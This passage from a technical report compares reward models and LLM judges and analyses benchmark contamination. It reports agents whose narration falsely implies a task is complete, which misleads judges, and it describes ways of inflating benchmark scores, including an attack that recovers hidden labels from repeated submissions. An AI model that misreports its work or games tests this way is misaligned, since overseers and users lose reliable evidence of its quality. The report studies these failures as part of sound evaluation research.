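A poor oracle can make the estimate worse than using human labels alone. If the oracle's scores and the human scores vary equally and the pool is large, the basic method helps only when their correlation exceeds 0.5. PPI++, a refinement, avoids this problem by multiplying the oracle's scores by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only human labels, and at λ = 1 it matches the basic method. With the best λ and a large pool, the share of human labels saved is the square of the correlation, which is 64% at a correlation of 0.8 but only 9% at 0.3. The correlation within a reward model's top quarter may well be low, because one chatbot's better answers to the same prompt are often similar in quality.

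The saving in human labels can be modest. Divekar used Claude 3 Sonnet to judge results for 60,000 searches, alongside human labels for 30, and estimated the share of the top four results that were relevant. The standard error fell from 4.45 to 3.50, about the same reduction as adding 18 or 19 human labels. The judge's labels cost $946, or about $50 for each human label saved. But 3,000 searches gave nearly the same precision as 60,000, and judging them would cost only about $47. In a labelled pool, someone has already paid for the cheap labels, so the next user gets any saving at no extra cost.

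The human-labelled sample must come from the same population as the pool. Labels for last year's prompts, or only for answers that looked suspicious, would measure the gap for a different population.

### Three newer methods

When an oracle gives only pass or fail verdicts, the classic way to correct for its error rates is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Suppose the oracle passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If it passes 48% of all answers, the true share of good ones is (0.48 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 40%. The two error rates are estimated from a human-labelled sample, and mistakes in them can greatly distort the result when the oracle is weak, because the denominator is close to zero. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this estimator in large samples.

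Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, make the correction more stable by limiting the judge's error rates to plausible values. If a judge caught 18 of 20 failures that people had found, their method assumes that its true detection rate lies between about 78% and 94%. It then finds the failure rate and error rates within these limits that best explain all the labels. The limits can introduce a small bias but reduce the variance. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower than with the strongest alternative when the researchers also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. Shen and colleagues estimated the failure rates of language models and did not test reward models.

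Another way to save labels is to buy the most informative ones. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, rank language models from pairwise votes and choose each comparison in light of earlier ones. In one experiment with ten models, 90% of comparisons involved a model that might still be the best, and the rest were random. With 10,000 votes per trial, the researchers tried to establish which model was best at a set level of confidence:

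| Choice of comparisons | Labels used | Trials that established the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Votes only | 38% |
| Targeted | Votes only | 52% |
| Targeted | Votes and LLM judges' scores | 74% |

Targeting distorts the data because some pairs appear far more often than others. The method corrects for this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability of choosing that pair, so a vote on a pair with a 2% chance counts 25 times as much as one on a pair with a 50% chance. In another experiment with targeted sampling, ordinary PPI++, which lacks this correction, produced 90% confidence intervals that missed the true value almost every time for at least one pair of models. The new method's intervals contained the true value at least 88% of the time for every pair.

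The human votes in these experiments were simulated by a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, so the results don't show how well the method copes with real people's inconsistencies. Sargent and colleagues also proved that, when preferences are noisy, an evaluator who stops sampling human votes on a pair altogether loses precision, even with a good judge.

Of the 2026 methods described here, only the one in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) has been tried on reward models. It combines the votes of many judges into a probability that one answer is better than another. One test used 174 reward models and 1,865 pairs from RewardBench 2, half for calibration and half for evaluation. The method weights each reward model by its record on the calibration pairs and reverses the vote of any that is usually wrong, so one that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time.

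Using all 174 models gave an average log loss (a penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct answer) of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate. Both are equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of about 99%. This suggests that a calibrated panel of reward models could serve as a cheap oracle. But calibration needed more than 900 labelled pairs, and the experiment did not use the panel to rank other reward models.

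### How many labels the RETA pool would need

Prediction-powered inference could check the RETA ranking without new theory. The number of human labels needed depends mainly on how far apart the reward models are. If people score n answers from each of two models' top quarters, and the gaps again have a standard deviation of 0.9, the difference between the two corrected averages has a standard error of 0.9√(2/n).

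Starling's lead over Ziya is about 0.165 points. Reducing the 95% margin of error to that size takes about 230 answers from each model, or 460 labels, which is about nine hours' work at the pace of Divekar's experts. Doing the same for Starling's lead of 0.013 points over Deberta would require people to score most of the 6,400 answers in each group, so treating those two models as tied is more sensible.

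The evaluator doesn't need to label any answer that both models placed in their top quarter, since it adds equally to both averages. If half of each top quarter is shared, the difference between the averages is half the difference between the unshared answers. This halves the standard error, so only a quarter as many labels are needed, or about 115 for Starling and Ziya. If Starling's lead disappeared after the correction, it probably ranked first because of its agreement with GPT-4.

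## Do closed models judge answers better than open ones?

None of the ten reward models in the RETA study came from a leading commercial laboratory, so evidence on closed models has to come from other tests, and their results are mixed. Among general language models used as judges, the best closed ones have usually beaten the best open ones. But small open models trained only to score answers have matched or beaten closed judges on tests of written answers. None of these tests included the reward models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train for their own use.

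### The first leaderboard

RewardBench, Ai2's benchmark from 2024, contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe how people verified which answer was better. Scores measure accuracy on these pairs. The prompts fall into four sections:

- ordinary chat
- harder chat, in which the worse answer often reads well but responds to a slightly different question
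- safety, where the model must prefer a refusal to a dangerous answer but not refuse harmless requests
- reasoning, which is mostly correct code against code with a bug, often only one or two tokens apart

Lambert and colleagues included only open models' scores in their paper. They put private providers' scores on the public leaderboard but left them out of the paper because outsiders could not reproduce them. ArmoRM, a trained scorer with eight billion parameters, ranked first with 89.0. The best general language model used as a judge, Llama 3 70B Instruct, scored 75.4 with almost nine times as many parameters.

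*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, June 2024) compares the scores of closed and open models. The next table groups these scores by access and model type, and gives the best general judge or trained scorer in each group. The scores differ slightly from those above because they omit a set of older test data that the original paper counted at half weight.

| | Trained reward model | General LLM judge |
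|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | ArmoRM, 90.8 | Llama 3 70B Instruct, 76.0 |
| Closed | Cohere's model of May 2024, 89.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 88.1 |

Closed models lead by 12.1 points among judges, while the open model leads by 1.3 points among trained scorers. A reader would conclude that open models judge better from comparing ArmoRM with Gemini, but would conclude the opposite from comparing Llama with Gemini.

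The table leaves out the overall leader, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B reward model, which scored 92.0. Wang and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, listed it as proprietary, but the company released the model's weights soon afterwards. That made it an open model without changing how well it judges answers.

Training data made a larger difference than access did. Wang and colleagues trained the same open base model, Llama 3 70B, on four public preference datasets with the same settings:

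| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless collection | 73.9 |
| The first HelpSteer | 66.1 |

The best dataset has only 10,681 prompts with two answers each, and it is not the largest. But at least three people rated every answer, and the researchers and their contractor discarded about half of all the ratings to improve quality.

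The open row also depends in part on a closed model, because ArmoRM's developers trained it partly on data generated by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues point out that providers' terms forbid customers from using such output to develop competing models. A company that wants to use an open reward model commercially may therefore have to rule out some of the strongest ones.

### Checked answers and human votes

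Preference Proxy Evaluations, published by Frick and colleagues in October 2024, tested models against two of the oracles described earlier, visitors to Chatbot Arena and programs that check answers. In the tests checked by programs, each model chose between a correct and an incorrect answer from the same language model. The table shows the share of correct choices on five public tests, where guessing would score 50%.

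| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Science | Code | Following instructions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B (open, trained) | 77% | 79% | 59% | 68% | 62% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 (closed judge), Arena-Hard prompt | 81% | 86% | 63% | 54% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (open judge), Arena-Hard prompt | 73% | 73% | 56% | 58% | 56% | 63% |
| Nemotron-4 340B (open, trained) | 70% | 65% | 57% | 49% | 63% | 61% |
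| Claude 3.5 (closed judge), AlpacaEval prompt | 66% | 63% | 56% | 52% | 57% | 59% |

Athene and Claude perform almost equally well on average, but Claude is ahead in knowledge, mathematics and science, and well behind in code. Some of the people who built the benchmark had also built Athene. This overlap is less worrying than it would be with an LLM judge as the oracle, because a program decided which answers were correct.

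The wording of the instructions mattered more than the choice between these two models. Claude scored nine points lower on average, and 23 lower in mathematics, with AlpacaEval's instructions than with Arena-Hard's. Both are public chatbot tests that rely on LLM judges. Arena-Hard's instructions require the judge to write its own answer before comparing the other two, which probably helps most when the judge has to work out a result. A trained scorer takes no such instructions, so its score is easier to reproduce but harder to improve without more training.

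The order changed when people were the oracle. GPT-4o agreed with 67.7% of votes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 67.3% and Athene with 66.6%. Each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, so the closed judges' lead over Athene is small and, in Claude's case, may be due to chance. Nemotron topped RewardBench but ranked below an eight-billion-parameter version of Athene on the checked answers.

According to Malik and colleagues, RMB, another benchmark from 2024, used an LLM to decide which answers were better. This makes it weaker evidence on whether closed models judge better than open ones, because a closed model related to that LLM could have the same kind of advantage that Starling-7B probably had in the RETA study.

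### One right answer among four

By 2025 the leading models had little room left to improve on RewardBench. Malik and colleagues released its successor, RewardBench 2, in June of that year, and models scored about 20 points lower on it. One reason is that a model earns the point only if it rates the correct answer above all three wrong ones. Another is that about 70% of the 1,865 prompts came from unpublished conversations with chatbots, so developers could not have seen them in earlier tests.

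The benchmark has six domains, and the oracle differs between them:

| Domain | Prompts | What sets the right answer apart | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | Two language models that agreed |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A checking program, with a manual check of quality |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the correct result | A majority vote among models' answers, then people |
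| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as it should | GPT-4o with written criteria, then people |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked | Nobody case by case: the wrong answers came from altered prompts |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | People |

The last domain, Ties, has its own scoring rule. A request to name a colour of the rainbow has seven right answers, and a good reward model should score all of them above "brown" without scoring red much higher than green. The Ties score therefore depends on whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. The overall result is the plain average of the six domain scores.

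| Model | Average | Factuality | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (open, trained) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, 72B (open, specialised judge) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed, general judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed, general judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

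Skywork, an open model with eight billion parameters, beat two of the strongest commercial models of the time, although contamination may account for some of its score. Its 4.6-point lead over Gemini also comes mostly from one domain, Focus, which contributes 3.0 points. Without Focus, Skywork would average 81.3 and Gemini 79.3. The wrong answers in Focus are competent replies to a slightly different question, and the best trained scorers almost always catch this flaw.

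Gemini led by 12.2 points in mathematics, a gap that is unlikely to be chance with 183 prompts. Claude 3.5 had similarly led Athene on checked answers a year earlier. A plausible reason for Gemini's lead is that a judge that reasons before it answers can redo a calculation, while a trained scorer has to produce its number in a single pass. Skywork led by 4.4 points in precise instructions, but chance could produce a gap of that size on 160 prompts.

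Several details of the set-up affect the closed judges' scores. Malik and colleagues tried two methods with each LLM judge and kept the better result, which helps the judges a little. In one method, the judge saw all four answers and picked the best. In the other, it rated each answer separately from 1 to 10 and often gave several the same rating. A two-way tie for first place earned half a point and a four-way tie a quarter, whereas trained scorers rarely tie. Some providers' content filters may also have blocked prompts in the safety domain, which would lower a closed judge's score for a reason unrelated to how well it judges.

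The factuality results show how much a judge's performance depends on what it is asked. GPT-4o first labelled the answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The researchers dropped the roughly 30% of cases in which the two models disagreed, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet had found the right answer in every remaining case. Yet it scored only 73.3% on factuality when it was tested as a judge. A likely explanation is that the test instructions asked about overall quality, so a well-written answer with a small error could win.

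All these closed models date from the first half of 2025, and their makers have since released several generations of stronger ones. The scores show how an open specialist compared with general judges at that time, but they cannot be used to rank the models on sale now.

### The same comparison among open models

Unlike Gemini, Skywork is open and was trained to score answers. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, October 2026) isolates the second difference by comparing Skywork-Reward-V2-8B with two general Qwen3 models, all with open weights, on the same items.

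| Test | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | Qwen3-8B as judge | Qwen3-32B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 97.6% | 77.8% | 86.8% |
| RewardBench 2, without Ties | 87.6% | 67.5% | 73.2% |
| RM-Bench (subtle differences in content) | 92.3% | 67.6% | 72.6% |
| JudgeBench (objective correctness) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 61.5% |

The trained scorer beat a general judge four times its size by 11 to 20 points, but it led Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 4.6 points on the full RewardBench 2. Its advantage over closed judges therefore probably comes from specialised training, despite the closed models' greater general ability. The trained scorer was also more consistent. Swapping the order of the answers changed only 0.2% of Skywork's decisions, because a scorer reads each answer on its own, compared with 21.9% of Qwen3-8B's.

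Nandakishore limited both judges to 64 tokens of output, too few to work through a problem. With a higher limit, the judges might have closed part of the gap, especially on JudgeBench. Any contamination in Skywork's training data would also widen the gap.

### Recordings of computer work

*OSReward*, from July 2026, tests how well models judge computer-using agents, which are models that click and type their way through a task. The judge has to decide whether a long series of actions really produced the result, whereas a judge of written answers has everything it needs on the page. *OSReward* is the most useful comparison of closed and open judges here because it holds the type of model fixed. All 27 judges are general models that can read images as well as text, and all received the same instructions. The test leaves out specialised reward models, which need their own input formats.

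Annotators wrote about 1,500 tasks for websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android phones. Colleagues removed the ambiguous or impossible ones, leaving about 800, which agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted. Three people independently reviewed each of 1,128 recordings, including every screenshot and every step of the agent's reasoning, and wrote down why the attempt had succeeded or failed. All three agreed on 75% of the recordings. Two senior reviewers settled the rest together and discarded 109 recordings with quality problems, which left 440 successes and 579 failures.

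Annotation took about 800 hours, an average of 47 minutes for each of the 1,019 remaining recordings. The annotators marked an agent as failing if it gave the right answer from memory without finding or checking it on the computer. The judges' instructions contained the same rule.

Each judge read the task, the agent's written thoughts and actions, and the last five screenshots, then returned a verdict of success or failure.

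| Judge | Access | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Cost of judging the set once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | $86.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | $45.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 87.0% | 96.6% | 79.8% | $2.02 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 85.9% | 95.5% | 79.2% | $20.37 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 85.8% | 95.2% | 78.6% | $7.96 |

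The best closed judge leads the best open one by 3.8 points, a gap that chance would not easily explain with about a thousand recordings. The 0.2-point gap between Claude and GPT-5.5 is too small to be meaningful. The 17 closed judges average 86.1% and the ten open ones 79.9%, though the open average would be 82.6% without three models from the Qwen3-VL series. Open judges were not always cheaper. Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model, was more accurate than the open Kimi K2.5 at a tenth of the price.

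### The hard subset

The researchers also selected 284 hard-to-judge recordings, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 69.7% on these and Kimi K2.5 to 54.8%, so the gap between them grew from 3.8 points to 14.9.

That larger gap comes partly from how the researchers built the subset. About 70% of its recordings are failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would score about 70%, the same as Claude. Raw accuracy on such a set therefore favors strict judges. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of successes accepted and the share of failures caught, so the program that always answers "failure" gets 50%.

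| Judge | Accuracy, hard subset | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 58.5% | 91.9% | 43.9% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.0% | 86.0% | 44.4% | 65.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.8% | 83.7% | 42.1% | 62.9% |

On balanced accuracy, Claude leads Kimi by 6.8 points, and Qwen3.5-397B is level with the two best closed judges. The subset has fewer than 90 successes, so differences of a few points may be chance. The leading closed judges are clearly stricter than the open ones on hard cases, but the evidence that they are better at telling success from failure is much weaker.

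Strictness is still useful in training, because rewarding an agent for a task it failed reinforces whatever it did wrong. Qwen3.5-397B would reward more than half of the hard failures, and Claude Opus 4.8 about three in ten. A developer could correct an overly lenient scorer by raising the score needed to pass, but couldn't do this with a judge that returns only one word.

### Why judges accept failed work

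Closed and open judges both tend to be lenient. Across all 27 judges, wrongly accepting a failure was three times as common as wrongly rejecting a success. Among the strongest judges, it was about twice as common. GPT-4o, a closed model, caught only 69.0% of failures on the full set. A few judges err towards rejection instead. GPT-5.2, for example, caught 92.2% of failures but rejected more than a quarter of successes.

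The researchers found the likely cause by varying the judges' input. Changing which screenshots the judges saw moved average accuracy by less than half a point, while removing the agent's written thoughts and actions lowered it by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of verdicts. The judges evidently rely more on the agent's account of its work than on screenshots of the result, so a confident false claim of success can mislead them. In one failed recording, the task required the agent to run `git status`. The command never appears in the terminal, but the agent's narration reads as though the work were complete. *OSReward* suggests explicitly telling judges to verify completion, but its researchers have not yet tested this.

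Individual verdicts are also less stable than the totals. When a judge evaluated the same recording again, with some randomness in its word choice, 6 to 9% of its verdicts changed. On 1,019 recordings, that is 61 to 92 verdicts, while the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.5 is only about 39. The changes largely cancel out in an average, so the ranking of the judges stays the same, but they still affect an agent in training because it receives each verdict as a separate reward.

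Combining judges helps little because they tend to fail on the same recordings. A majority vote of the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge and cost several times as much, even though at least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of recordings. Judges from different companies agreed with each other nearly as much as judges from the same company did, so an open judge provides little independent check on a closed one.

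The judges were even weaker at grading. People had rated how efficiently each successful agent worked and how closely it kept to the user's intent. GPT-5.5 reproduced these grades best, scoring 63.5% on a measure where a judge that always returns the same grade gets 50%. Even the best closed judge would be a poor choice of oracle for this kind of work when the oracle must score on a scale, as RETA requires.

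### OS-Shepherd, a cheap open specialist

The researchers then trained two open reward models for computer tasks, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, and released the weights and training data. Labelling the roughly 70,000 recordings they used by hand would have taken tens of thousands of hours, so they collected verdicts from several strong judges and kept a recording only when almost all the judges agreed and none of the strongest dissented. The models also learned to write justifications from examples that mostly came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. A second, shorter stage used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 recordings, mainly failures that looked like successes.

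| Model | Accuracy, full set | Failures caught, full set | Accuracy, hard subset | Balanced accuracy, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 76.7% | 59.9% | 39.4% | 55.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 86.0% | 60.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, before training | 82.2% | 74.5% | 51.1% | 60.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 86.2% | 62.7% | 64.3% |

The small model matched the average of the closed judges and slightly passed Kimi K2.5. Much of the improvement came from the model becoming stricter. On the hard subset, its accuracy rose by 20.8 points but its balanced accuracy rose by only 6.0. On the full set, the share of successes it accepted fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. Using nearly four times as many parameters improved results only slightly further on the hard subset and not at all on the full set.

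Price is the stronger argument for OS-Shepherd. Judging the full set with the 9B model costs an estimated $1.36. A modest training run of 200 updates, each with 16 tasks and 16 attempts per task, needs 51,200 verdicts. At the benchmark's average price per recording, those verdicts would cost about $4,300 with Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. The saving is much smaller against a cheap closed judge such as Gemini 3 Flash, which would cost about $100. Gemini was also slightly more accurate than OS-Shepherd on the full set, but it caught only 44.4% of the hard failures, compared with 57.6% for OS-Shepherd.

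OS-Shepherd had some advantages in this test. Its developers also built the benchmark, designed the training using what they had learned from the 27 judges, and collected part of the training data on the same computer set-up. But they checked that no training task closely resembled a test task. People labelled the test data and other models labelled the training data, so the result does not just measure agreement with the models that labelled the training data.

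### What "open" and "closed" stand for

Publishing a model's weights has no direct effect on how well the model judges. Access matters in these comparisons only because it tends to go with size, budget, training data and, above all, whether the model is general or specialist. The open entries near the top of the written-answer tests are mostly trained reward models, while the closed entries are nearly all general commercial models instructed to act as judges.

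Much of the apparent conflict disappears when general judges and trained scorers are compared separately. Among general judges, the best closed model led the best open one by 12.1 points on RewardBench, 5 points on checked answers, 2.4 points on human votes and 3.8 points on computer recordings. The tests are too different for these figures to show whether the gap is shrinking. LMUnit, an open judge, beat Gemini on RewardBench 2, but it doesn't really count as a general judge because Contextual AI trained it specifically for evaluation. Among trained scorers, the only closed models with published scores here are two from Cohere, released in 2024, and the better one scored 1.3 points below the open ArmoRM.

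The kind of task also explains part of the disagreement. General judges do well on tasks that require working something out, such as mathematics. Trained scorers do well when the difference between two answers resembles the differences in their training pairs, as when one reply drifts off the question. A benchmark's average therefore depends on how many domains of each kind it includes. If RewardBench 2 had counted mathematics three times and each other domain once, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have averaged 82.1 and Skywork 82.5.

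Separating the effect of access from that of model type would require comparing open and closed reward models trained on the same preference data and tested on the same answers. Outsiders can't do this because they can't train a laboratory's closed base model. The laboratory could, and its internal reward models may well be better than any model in these tables, because they combine specialised training with a stronger base. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that a stronger base helps. With the same HelpSteer2 data, moving from Llama 3 70B to NVIDIA's then-internal 340-billion-parameter model raised the RewardBench score from 88.8 to 92.0.

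## What happens to the scores when the test labels are public?

Public labels can inflate a reward model's test score even when developers don't intend to cheat. Developers can train on the test answers or close copies of them, or build many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on the test.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls it "benchleaking" when a test's examples enter the training data. RAFT-3B is a known case only because its developers disclosed that they had trained it on half of a public test set.

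Close copies include paraphrases, arithmetic problems with the numbers changed, and data with the same quirks as the test. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the preferred answer often puts its result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model that favours boxed results can score well on these pairs without checking any mathematics. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used 500 cases from RewardBench 2 to develop instructions for a judge, then tested the judge on the other 1,263 (excluding Ties). The test cases were new to the judge but came from the same source, so its score is not directly comparable with that of a judge developed on other data.

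Choosing by test score is the hardest of these to detect because no test example enters the training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025) advise developers to watch public benchmark scores and stop buying data when another million pairs adds less than, say, 0.3 points. They chose between their own checkpoints using separate, human-verified pairs, but developers who follow the advice will partly fit their data to the tests.

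### Why word matching misses copies

The usual defence is to search the training data for runs of consecutive words, called n-grams, that also appear in the test. Liu and colleagues removed every training example that shared 13 consecutive words with a test prompt. Lambert reports that the developers of Tülu 3, an open language model, searched for runs of eight words and found test prompts in several popular datasets, including UltraFeedback, a common source of training data for reward models.

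This search misses paraphrases. Someone could rewrite the prompt "A shop sells pens at three for two pounds. How much do twelve pens cost?" as "What would you pay for a dozen pens if every three cost £2?" The answer is the same, but the two versions share no two consecutive words. In multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options or changing "A)" to "a." can be enough to break a matching run of words. A 13-word search can never match a prompt of fewer than 13 words. Searching for shorter runs catches more copies but also flags ordinary phrases, which someone then has to review.

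Test prompts can leak into training data by accident. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, recounts that Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's lead author, found test prompts in Skywork's first preference dataset, from September 2024. The prompts came from Magpie, a method in which a chat model receives an empty user turn and writes the user's question. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained its chat model on some of these prompts and the model had then reproduced them.

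Skywork removed the overlapping examples and released new versions of its reward models. Liu and colleagues report that the eight-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1, and the larger model's from 93.8 to 94.3. The overlap probably hadn't raised the original scores much, although one training run of each version isn't enough to rule out a small effect.

### The repeated-letter test

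Zhilin Wang, HelpSteer2's first author, became suspicious of Skywork-Reward-V2 when it appeared in July 2025. Its flagship model beat earlier models on all seven benchmarks in the paper, some of which had little room for improvement. The most surprising result was on JudgeBench, whose hard questions usually favour models that reason at length. Skywork had not released the training data, so Wang looked for indirect evidence.

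JudgeBench has 154 knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Each prompt ends with an instruction to repeat the chosen letter five times, so an answer of K also includes KKKKK. The repetition adds no information because the answer already gives the letter once. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, then scored five Skywork models again. The last column gives each drop in score as a number of questions.

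| Model | Original | After deletion | Drop in points | Net questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million pairs (flagship) | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 | 21 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 26 million pairs | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 | 7 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B, 26 million pairs | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 | 9 |
| V0.1, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 | 8 or 9 |
| V0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 | 9 |

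The model that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on RewardBench 2 is the one in the second row, not the flagship.

Each model faced the same questions twice, so the sampling error depends on how many verdicts changed. If b questions went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the standard error of the net loss, in questions, is

$$\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{154}}.$$

Wang gives only the net loss, so the standard error of the flagship's drop depends on how many questions moved in its favour. It is 2.8 points if none did and 4.0 points if ten did. Either way, a drop of 13.6 points is far more than chance would produce. Whether the flagship differs from its relatives is less certain. Its drop is 9 points larger than that of the 26-million-pair version, and the standard error of this difference is 3.2 to 5.2 points if the two models' errors are independent. The difference is therefore between 1.7 and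 2.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

The drop in all five models' scores may have a cause other than contamination. The repeated letters put the choice close to the end of the answer, where a trained scorer computes its score. The flagship's larger drop suggests that it relied more on this format, which it could have learned from JudgeBench itself or from other data in the same style. Lambert cautions that a drop on altered questions does not confirm contamination, because a model may have been trained for a particular format.

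Two details of Skywork's method are evidence against a simple leak. The instruction to repeat the letter is 15 words long, so the 13-word filter should have removed any training prompt that contained it, unless someone dismissed the match as a stock phrase. The flagship's additional pairs came from a pool of rejected data and had their preferences reversed, so a correctly labelled JudgeBench pair in that pool would have trained the model to prefer the wrong answer.

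Wang also suspected that the base model had contributed, because the Llama version did much better than the Qwen version trained on the same data. Two of the gaps he cites, 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, match those between the Qwen version and the flagship, which was trained on more data. In Liu and colleagues' figures, the gaps with equal data are 10.2 and 6.6 points.

A simple follow-up test could distinguish between the explanations by adding the repeated letters to answers to MMLU-Pro questions that are not in JudgeBench. If the flagship's score rose as much on those questions, it would have learned the format. If its score rose only on the 154 questions in JudgeBench, it was probably trained on them.

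Skywork does not seem to have replied to Wang directly. The paper's first two versions date from 2 and 3 July 2025, and a later revision describes a stricter contamination check. Liu and colleagues searched prompts and answers for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, used a language model to dismiss common phrases, and report that no real contamination remained. They do not describe a search for paraphrases. The revision also compares models with human judgements on an internal test set, where the 26-million-pair Llama version agreed with people 81.2% of the time and GPT-4o 74.3%. This is some evidence that the Llama model's ability extends beyond public benchmarks, but the comparison leaves out the flagship model, which Wang had singled out.

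### Leaks in the base model

A base model may have memorised the test even if the developer cleans every preference pair. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, tested four public base models for this. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any options and the reference answer.

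| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh, since the model might have answered some of those questions correctly without the leak. But the leakage rates are minimums, because they exclude paraphrases and anything a model has memorized but does not reproduce.

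None of the 20 benchmarks was designed for reward models, but reward-model tests borrow from them. RM-Bench, for example, takes some prompts from HumanEval. A reward model built on ERNIE could recognise a correct HumanEval program from memory, even if its preference data contained no test items. JudgeBench takes its knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, and the near-zero rates for MMLU-Pro make wholesale memorisation of those questions seem less likely. However, the study did not test Llama 3.1, the base of Skywork's flagship reward model.

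Four models are too few to estimate how common the problem is across the industry. The study does show that heavy leakage is avoidable, since DeepSeek and Hy3 lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points on average under the same correction.

### Using one test many times

Suppose a developer builds 20 equally good versions of a reward model, scores each on the RETA pool and reports the best. If chance moves each version's RETA on a single prompt by a standard deviation of 0.05, independently of the others, it moves the average over 100 prompts by a standard deviation of 0.005. The highest of 20 such averages is typically 1.87 standard deviations, or about 0.009, too high. That is about the same as the 0.0085 spread between the top seven models in the RETA study. Versions of the same model share many errors, so the real inflation may be smaller.

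Hiding the labels does not fully prevent this, because every score a server returns reveals something about them. On a test with 100 hidden right-or-wrong labels, a competitor could submit 100 sets of random guesses, reverse each set that scores below 50%, and take a majority vote on every item. The vote would be right about 79% of the time on that test and no better than guessing on any other. With 1,865 labels, the same attack reaches only about 57%. Against the RETA pool's 25,600 labels, 100 random rankings would recover roughly 5% of the possible gain. Choosing among real versions of a model is the greater danger there, because it exploits the small number of prompts.

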